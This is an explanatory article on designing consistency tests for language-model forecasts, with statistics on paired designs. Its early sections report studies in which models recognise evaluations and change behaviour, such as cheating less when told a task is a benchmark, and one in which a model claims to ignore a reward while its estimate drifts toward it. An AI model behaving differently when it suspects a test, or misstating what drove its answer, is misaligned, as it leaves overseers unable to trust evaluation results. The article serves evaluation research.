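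In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. That same month, Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put this awareness into words.

The most recent figures rely partly on the models' internal activity. An investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews each audit transcript, and an AI judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects a specific choice the model made to its recognition that it was being tested. Citing Anthropic's documents, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic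 gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is not comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, because the Sonnet figure counts only refusals and remarks that the model wrote out. Both figures come from audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. They show that models can recognise tests of that kind, but a pair of election questions contains far fewer signs of a test.

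### Recognising a test question without guessing its purpose

A model may recognise that a question comes from a test without working out what the test is for. Donnelly and colleagues measured the two separately in Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weights model. They used an AI judge to find passages of reasoning where the model identified the prompt as a test question, and passages where the model treated the prompt as an attempt to evaluate its behaviour. The table gives the percentage of prompts with each kind of passage.

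| Prompts | Identified a test question | Suspected an intention to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning problems) | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| SG-Bench (attempts to bypass safety training) | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| WildChat (real conversations with users) | 7.5% | 9.5% |

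The model often identified exam questions as test questions but almost never discussed what the evaluator wanted. With harmful requests, it did the opposite. It also suspected an evaluation in 9.5% of real conversations. Some of these suspicions were probably wrong, although some of the users may really have been testing a chatbot.

Asking related questions in separate contexts hides the purpose of a consistency test better than it hides the fact that the model is being tested. "Will X win the election? Answer with a probability between 0 and 1" looks like a benchmark question even in a fresh context. A model that recognises it as one may forecast more carefully, but it has no particular reason to suspect that the tester will compare its forecast with its answer to "Will someone other than X win?" When both questions appear in the same context, the purpose is much easier to guess.

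Donnelly and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. With a system prompt that reminded the model of this role, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench requests. The symbol therefore tracked recognition of test questions, not suspicion about the purpose of a request. When they added a statement to the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset where they tried it.

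The researchers then tried to predict from the model's internal activity whether the symbol would appear. They compared three families of methods on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method had a median score of 0.717 across four datasets and did no better than chance on one of them. Even a tester with full access to a model's internals can't yet reliably tell whether a particular question revealed the test.

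### Whether recognising a test changes the answers

Changing how strongly a model recognises a test is a better way to find out whether recognition affects its behaviour than observation alone. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* (2025) reports that the model then mentioned testing much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

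This effect can occur without any wish to deceive. According to Transformer, Anthropic suspects that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Asking related questions together can likewise remind a model of a rule of probability.

A simpler method is to tell the model about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model cheated in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without the line. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the results tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. But it suggests that two versions of a model can respond very differently to the same information,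 so an earlier version's results may not apply to a new one.

Other research has found smaller effects. In their review, Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and others (2026), who found that adding or removing statements about testing in the reasoning of open-weights models had at most small effects on the models' answers. They also cite Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who found that changing test awareness inside models shifted their safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions.

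There is much less evidence about consistency itself. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a negation test, it made fewer negation errors but more errors of other kinds. Their prompt also included instructions and a worked example, so the improvement on negation may not have come from knowing about the test.

For probability questions, it is particularly hard to tell whether evaluation awareness made a model's answers consistent. If its answers to the two election questions sum to 1.12 in separate contexts but to exactly 1 in the same context, the model may have suspected a consistency test. Or it may have noticed that the two probabilities should sum to 1 and answered accordingly, as it would for any user. Both explanations predict the same answers. Mentions of a test in the model's reasoning would support the first explanation, but their absence would not rule it out.

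### When one question is enough

Separate contexts prevent a model from seeing a pattern across questions, but it can still give a socially desirable answer to a single question. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* using vignettes, which are short descriptions of people or situations that vary several details at once. Social scientists use vignettes partly because they hide the purpose of a study. Someone rating a prospective tenant described by job, hobby, family and gender may not realise that the researcher is studying prejudice.

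Weeber and colleagues compared people's ratings with those of eleven open-weights models that had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each person rated eight vignettes, while the models rated each vignette over repeated runs. In one task, participants imagined being a landlord and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans. Four of the six instruction-tuned models rated trans women 0.05 to 0.15 points higher, and the other two showed almost no difference.

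All six instruction-tuned models still leaned towards stereotypical answers overall in BBQ, a multiple-choice test that includes questions with too little information to answer. Weeber and colleagues suggest that explicit words such as "trans" in a vignette trigger favourable responses that models learned in post-training, the further training that follows their initial training on text.

If so, a model can give socially desirable answers without inferring that it is being tested, and separate contexts would not prevent this. But Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this explanation, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with it. For example, the base version of Mistral 7B, which had no instruction tuning, rated trans women 0.17 points higher. BBQ's answer options also refer to social groups, so trigger words alone do not explain why the models favoured these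 groups in one task and not in the other.

Sometimes a single prompt reveals an attempt to influence the answer, and the model is influenced anyway. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for factual estimates in separate prompts that differed only in a detail that should not affect the estimate. One prompt asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million.

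In an example from Betley and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it would ignore the reward in the prompt, which it called an attempt to manipulate its answer. It began with an estimate of 54 million, then repeatedly revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. Comparing answers to separate prompts that reward high and low estimates can still reveal this bias, even if the model denies it.

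Using many variants of a scenario does not help if the scenario looks like a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from one set of safety tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests consisted of many variants of three extreme scenarios, such as one that tempted the model to blackmail someone. In all three scenarios, the model often mentioned being tested, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognised many of the other variants as tests without saying so. Running each variant in a fresh context would not solve this, because the model could still recognise the scenario each time.

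## Choosing a design and separating the effects

A tester may find that a model's answers to related questions are incoherent in separate contexts but coherent in a joint prompt. Both findings can be correct because they support different claims about the model. The tester should decide which claim to test before choosing between separate contexts and a joint prompt.

### Matching the design to the claim

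| Claim | Design | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Different users get compatible answers | Separate contexts | One user hears that X has a 0.62 chance, another that "someone other than X" has 0.50 |
| A user can rely on the answers throughout a conversation | One conversation of realistic length | The forecast for X changes between the second turn and the twentieth, with no new information |
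| The model can apply the rule when it sees both questions | Joint prompt | The two probabilities in one reply do not sum to 1 |
| The model has a stable belief about X's chances | Separate contexts and a shared context | The answers conflict in either design, or X's chance depends on the design |

Filbry and colleagues wanted to use a model's stated probabilities in a simulated research project, where the model receives the hypotheses, starting probabilities and evidence in one chat. They therefore tested for coherence within a chat, which they describe as a weaker hypothesis than coherence across chats. Coherence within a chat would not be enough for a project that divides the work among several agents, each with its own context.

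*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) describes a more realistic test of the second claim than asking two questions in a row. The model answers the last message of a conversation with the full history, then answers the same message alone, with the same instructions and output format. In a third version, a short summary replaces the history. The history may contain facts that the model needs, so a difference between the answers is not necessarily a fault. A tester interested in consistency should choose final messages that make sense on their own.

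A claim that a model has a stable belief is the hardest to support. Suppose a model gives X a probability of 0.62 and "someone other than X" 0.38 in separate contexts, but 0.55 and 0.45 in a joint prompt. Both pairs sum to 1, so the model passes both coherence tests, but its forecast for X differs by 0.07 between the two designs.

### Seven conditions for two questions

A single experiment can cover all four claims, at least for short conversations. Let A be "Will X win the election?" and B be "Will someone other than X win?" Let U be an unrelated question of the same length, such as one about when a bridge will open. The tester runs these conditions for every election in the test:

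1. A alone
2. A alone again
3. B alone
4. A, then B in the next turn
5. B, then A in the next turn
6. A and B in one prompt, with each order used equally often
7. A followed by U in one prompt

| Effect | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Random variation | A alone, first round against second |
| Incoherence | A alone plus B alone, against 1 and the noise floor |
| Carry-over | B after A against B alone, and A after B against A alone |
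| Order | The A-then-B conversation against the B-then-A conversation |
| Added length | A with U in one prompt against A alone |
| Seeing the related question | A with B in one prompt against A with U in one prompt |

Unlike answers to joint prompts, the first answer in each sequence also counts as separate-context data if the instructions match those for single questions and do not mention that another question is coming. The A-then-B conversations then provide a third round of answers to A, and the B-then-A conversations provide the second round of answers to B needed for the noise floor. If these first answers differ from the single-question answers by more than chance, the setups differ in some way the tester did not intend.

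Lambdin and Shaffer used students' first answers in the same way and note that this halved their sample size. List notes that first-period data remain usable even if carry-over spoils the second period. Someone testing a model has less need to conserve data, because running more fresh contexts costs little.

Condition 7 is a control for the joint prompt. The equivalent control for the sequences is to ask U first, then B. A tester who finds large carry-over should add it.

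The unrelated material should be ordinary text. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small Qwen model got 59.1% of exam questions right without filler, 57.5% with neutral text that brought the context to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% when whitespace filled the space instead. Ordinary text can shift answers too. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) found that lengthening company filings with unrelated accounting and legal prose changed the general level of the model's judgements. One extra question about a bridge will probably do little, but a tester who inserts thousands of tokens should measure the filler's effect first.

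Running the conditions in a mixed order also helps. If a tester asks every A on Monday and every B on Friday, and the provider updates the model on Wednesday, the effects of the update will look like incoherence. List calls the assumption that nothing relevant changes between measurements "temporal stability".

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs the seven conditions on 200 elections, repeats each condition ten times per election, and averages the answers.

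| Condition | "X wins" | "Someone other than X wins" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.62 | | 1.12 (with B alone) |
| A alone again | 0.62 | | |
| B alone | | 0.50 | |
| A, then B | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| B, then A | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| A and B in one prompt | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| A and U in one prompt | 0.61 | | |

The separate answers sum to 1.12 on average. Positive and negative errors can cancel in that average, so the tester also calculates the average absolute difference between each election's sum and 1. This is 0.14, compared with a noise floor of 0.04, so random variation explains only a small part of the incoherence. In the joint prompt, every sum is within 0.01 of 1.

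Carry-over is large in both directions. The answer to B falls from 0.50 to 0.39 when B follows A, and the answer to A falls from 0.62 to 0.51 when A follows B. Each conversation is almost coherent, but the probability of X is about 0.62 in one and 0.51 in the other, so the order of the questions matters as much as before. Added length explains little, because including U lowers the answer to A by 0.01, while including B lowers it by 0.04.

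The tester can conclude from these results that two users who ask about the same election from opposite sides will often get incompatible forecasts. A single user who asks both questions in a row will get compatible forecasts, but they will depend on which question comes first. The model can also apply the rule for negations when both questions are in the same context. A tester who had used only separate contexts might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't apply the rule.

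The model puts X's chances at 0.62, 0.58 or 0.51 depending on the presentation, so the results do not support the claim that it has a stable belief about them. They also give no reason to treat the joint answer of 0.58 as the model's real opinion or as the most accurate forecast.

The experiment still needs a paraphrase control. If "Is X going to be elected?" gets 0.50 in a fresh context, the model's answers change by 0.12 without any negation, so the tester has no evidence of a special problem with negations.

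### Isolating self-commitment

The fall in B from 0.50 to 0.39 could come from the extra turn, from question A, or from the model's answer to A. Two more conditions separate these causes. In one, the model answers U and then B. In the other, the conversation includes question A, but a placeholder replaces the model's answer to A, as in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. If B gets 0.50 after U and 0.49 after A with the answer hidden, the extra turn has no effect, the question accounts for 0.01 of the fall, and the answer accounts for the other 0.10.

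A tester can measure how strongly the answer to B depends on the answer to A by writing the answer to A into the model's turn. Suppose this forced answer is 0.30 in one set of conversations and 0.90 in another, and the model answers B with 0.68 in the first set and 0.14 in the second. Raising the forced answer by 0.60 lowers the answer to B by 0.54, so the slope is −0.9. By the formula for derived answers, the weight on derivation is 0.9, which means the model derives its second answer almost entirely from the first.

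The model might use any number in the conversation this way, whoever supplied it. To check, the tester can put a forecast of 0.62 in the user's message and attribute it to another forecaster. If B then gets 0.45, the number alone accounts for 0.04 of the fall from 0.49. The remaining 0.06, from 0.45 to 0.39, occurs only when the number appears as the model's own answer, so it is the best estimate of self-commitment. The two versions should be worded as similarly as possible, since a bare number and a sentence about another forecaster may not be equally persuasive.

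The order of the possible answers in the instructions may also matter. Armstrong used two system prompts that listed "Yes" and "No" in opposite orders and averaged the results. Other studies could easily do the same.

### Studying test recognition

Salecha and colleagues varied the number of questions per context, and a tester can adapt their method to elections. The tester asks A alone, with four other questions, or with nineteen. The other questions are either all about the same election or all about unrelated subjects. Comparing lists of different lengths shows the effect of a longer list, and comparing related and unrelated lists of the same length shows the effect of the questions being related.

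Asking related questions in the same context also makes the logical rule visible to the model, so the tester needs to measure evaluation awareness separately. One option is to copy each finished conversation and ask the model in the copy whether it looked like a test and, if so, what the test was for. This can't affect the original answers, which are already complete. The question itself may suggest a test, so the tester should also ask it after ordinary conversations for comparison.

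The tester can also tell the model about the test. *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)* (2025) describes an experiment that presented each exchange either as one block of text or as a chat with several turns, and either with or without an introduction about taking part in a scientific study. Four models received all four versions of 30 exchanges, for a total of 480 trials.

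A consistency test can use the same layout. One factor is whether the questions are asked in separate contexts or in a joint prompt, and the other is whether the prompt includes a note that they come from a forecasting test. In the invented example, suppose the note lowers the sum of the separate answers from 1.12 to 1.02. Recognising a test could then plausibly explain much of the joint prompt's effect. If the sum stays at 1.12 even though the awareness measure rises, the visible rule is a better explanation. The note should not mention consistency, because that would suggest the rule as well as the test.

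### Why within-subjects designs are more powerful with people

Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn describe the choice between designs as a trade-off, in a summary quoted in *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger, 2014). Within-subjects designs risk "potentially spurious effects", while between-subjects designs risk "less powerful tests", which are less likely to detect an effect that exists.

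Within-subjects designs gain power because two measurements of the same person tend to be similar. If a and b are the two measurements, the variance of their difference is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

where the covariance, Cov(a, b), measures how much a and b rise and fall together. With two separate groups, there are no pairs, so the last term is missing.

List gives an example in which six sports card dealers each quoted a price to a male and a female buyer. The variance of the prices was 170 for men and 130 for women, and the covariance was 65. If separate groups of dealers had quoted to men and women, the variance of the difference in price would be 170 + 130, or 300. Pairing each dealer's two quotes reduces it to 300 − 2 × 65, or 170, because it removes the variation between dealers who charge everyone more and those who charge everyone less. The gap between the average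 prices for men and women was $10 when both of each dealer's quotes counted, but only $1.67 when only the first did.

Bellemare and colleagues simulated workplace experiments and found that between-subjects designs generally needed four to eight times as many subjects as within-subjects designs. To detect an effect 80% of the time with relatively little noise in the data, a within-subjects design needed 20 to 218 subjects, depending on the scenario, and a between-subjects design needed 232 to 1,054.

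This extra power doesn't help if the first condition changes the response to the second. List describes an experiment by Uri Gneezy in which people judged a car salesman who had lied about a fault. When the repair cost $250, 36% of those who read only that version called the lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who also read a version with a $1,000 repair. Testing more subjects would make each estimate more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

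### Why the gain is smaller for one model

A researcher studying people can get the covariance only by asking the same person twice, which carries some risk that the first answer will affect the second. A model tester can avoid that risk by pairing answers about the same election from two fresh contexts.

In the invented experiment, the two quantities to compare are the chance of X winning according to A, and the chance implied by B, which is 1 minus B's answer. Their difference is the amount by which the two probabilities exceed 1. Suppose each quantity has a standard deviation of 0.25 across elections, because some candidates are favourites and others have little chance, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The variance of the difference is then

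0.0625 + 0.0625 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.0625 = 0.0125

The standard error, which measures how precisely the tester knows the average, is √(0.0125/200), or about 0.008. A 95% confidence interval for the average excess of 0.12 runs from about 0.10 to 0.14. If the tester had asked A about 200 elections and B about 200 different ones, the standard error would have been 0.025 and the interval would have run from 0.07 to 0.17.

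Putting both questions in one conversation would make the answers agree more closely, but it wouldn't increase statistical power, because the tester would then be measuring the excess within a conversation instead of the excess between separate users' answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a similar formula for comparing two models on the same questions, where the covariance comes only from the questions because the random parts of the two scores are independent. They are also independent when one model answers in two fresh contexts, but not when the model can read its first answer.

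### Repeated answers and related questions

Asking each question several times reduces random variation, but it does not reduce the real differences between elections. With n elections and K answers to each question, the variance of the average excess is

(V + N/K) / n

where V is the variance of the true excess across elections, and N is the random variance that the two questions contribute together in a single round. Suppose V is 0.0100 and N is 0.0250, which gives the 0.0125 above when K is 10.

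| Elections | Answers per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.008 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.007 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.006 |

Repeats are often worth having at first. Going from one answer to ten is a clear improvement, but going from ten to a hundred helps less than doubling the number of elections. Miller recommends stopping once N/K is much smaller than V. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives an example that compares two models on 164 coding problems. The smallest statistically significant difference is 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

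Because the ten answers to one question are not independent evidence about elections in general, the tester should average them first and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. The same problem arises when one election appears in several pairs of questions, such as a negation pair, a paraphrase pair and a pair about the winning margin. If the model misjudges X, the error may affect all of them.

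*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for this loss of information, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of results in each group and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how similar the results within a group are. With four pairs of questions for each of 200 elections and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 800 results are worth only 320 independent ones. Very weak correlations matter when groups are large. Across nine comparisons of models on an exam with about 859 questions per subject, the median ICC was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. In one comparison it was 31.5.

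Miller solves this by calculating clustered standard errors, which allow for similarity within each group. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Another solution is to draw many new samples from the data, each of which must consist of whole groups, and see how much the result varies. Armstrong resampled whole topics, each with 30 pairs of questions, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resampled whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when questions come in groups, and recommends Bayesian methods that model the groups directly.

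### When the answers hardly vary

If a model gives the same answer all ten times, the noise floor estimated from those repeats is close to zero, so even a trivial difference between A and B will exceed it. Yes-or-no answers also may not show how close the model was to giving the other answer. The tester should therefore set a threshold for near-deterministic answers in advance, as Kang did, and separately report the pairs that meet it.

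It often helps to ask the model for a numerical probability, or to read the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" where the provider allows it. Reading these probabilities once replaces taking many samples, but it works only if the model answers without reasoning first. A tester who uses Armstrong's log-odds should also report how many sampled answers change.

Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce random variation. Suppose a model says yes to A with probability 0.55 and yes to B with probability 0.52. The sum is 1.07, a modest incoherence, but at temperature 0 the model says yes to both, which looks like a complete contradiction. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.45, the incoherence is much larger, but at temperature 0 the model says yes to A and no to B, which looks consistent. The tester should use the temperature at which people will run the model.

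### Showing that a model is coherent

A test with ten elections might miss a large effect, so finding no significant incoherence in a joint prompt doesn't show that the model is coherent. The tester should decide in advance how much incoherence is small enough to ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval is within that limit. In the invented experiment, every joint sum is within 0.01 of 1, so the result would meet a limit of 0.02.

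*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines such limits with two checks on the method. The first compares two samples from the same model, where the correct result is no difference. Here, the two rounds of A alone provide this comparison. The second checks that the method can detect a known effect. For example, a tester could add 0.05 to the model's answers to B and see whether the analysis finds the extra incoherence.

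To claim that the two designs give different results, the tester needs to compare them directly, because incoherence can be statistically significant in one design and not in the other even when the two estimates are close. For each election, the tester subtracts the excess in the joint prompt from the excess in separate contexts, then averages these differences and calculates a confidence interval for the average. The average difference in the invented experiment is 0.12.

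### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to see which claim the results support and to repeat the test. A report should state:

- the claim, the main comparison, and any thresholds, with a note of which ones the tester chose before seeing the data
- the exact model version, the dates of the test, the system prompt, the temperature and the reasoning setting
- whether the model had memory, search, tools or shared files, and how the tester kept the contexts fresh
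- the full wording of the questions and filler, the order of questions and answer options, and who wrote any earlier answers in the conversation
- whether the probabilities came from the model's text, its token probabilities or repeated samples, and how many answers were unusable
- the number of elections or other topics, question pairs and repeats, and how the analysis grouped them
- the noise floor and the result for paraphrases
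- the results for each condition and each order, with confidence intervals, before any averaging across them
- the share of near-deterministic answers
- how the tester measured evaluation awareness, or that the test did not measure it

Kang's results with swapped labels showed that averages across conditions can be misleading. Kang also recorded the details of every run, including the model revision, formatting template and random seeds. These records proved useful when a later check found that generating many answers in one batch could distort the answers. Kang repeated the affected checks one answer at a time, and every verdict stayed the same.
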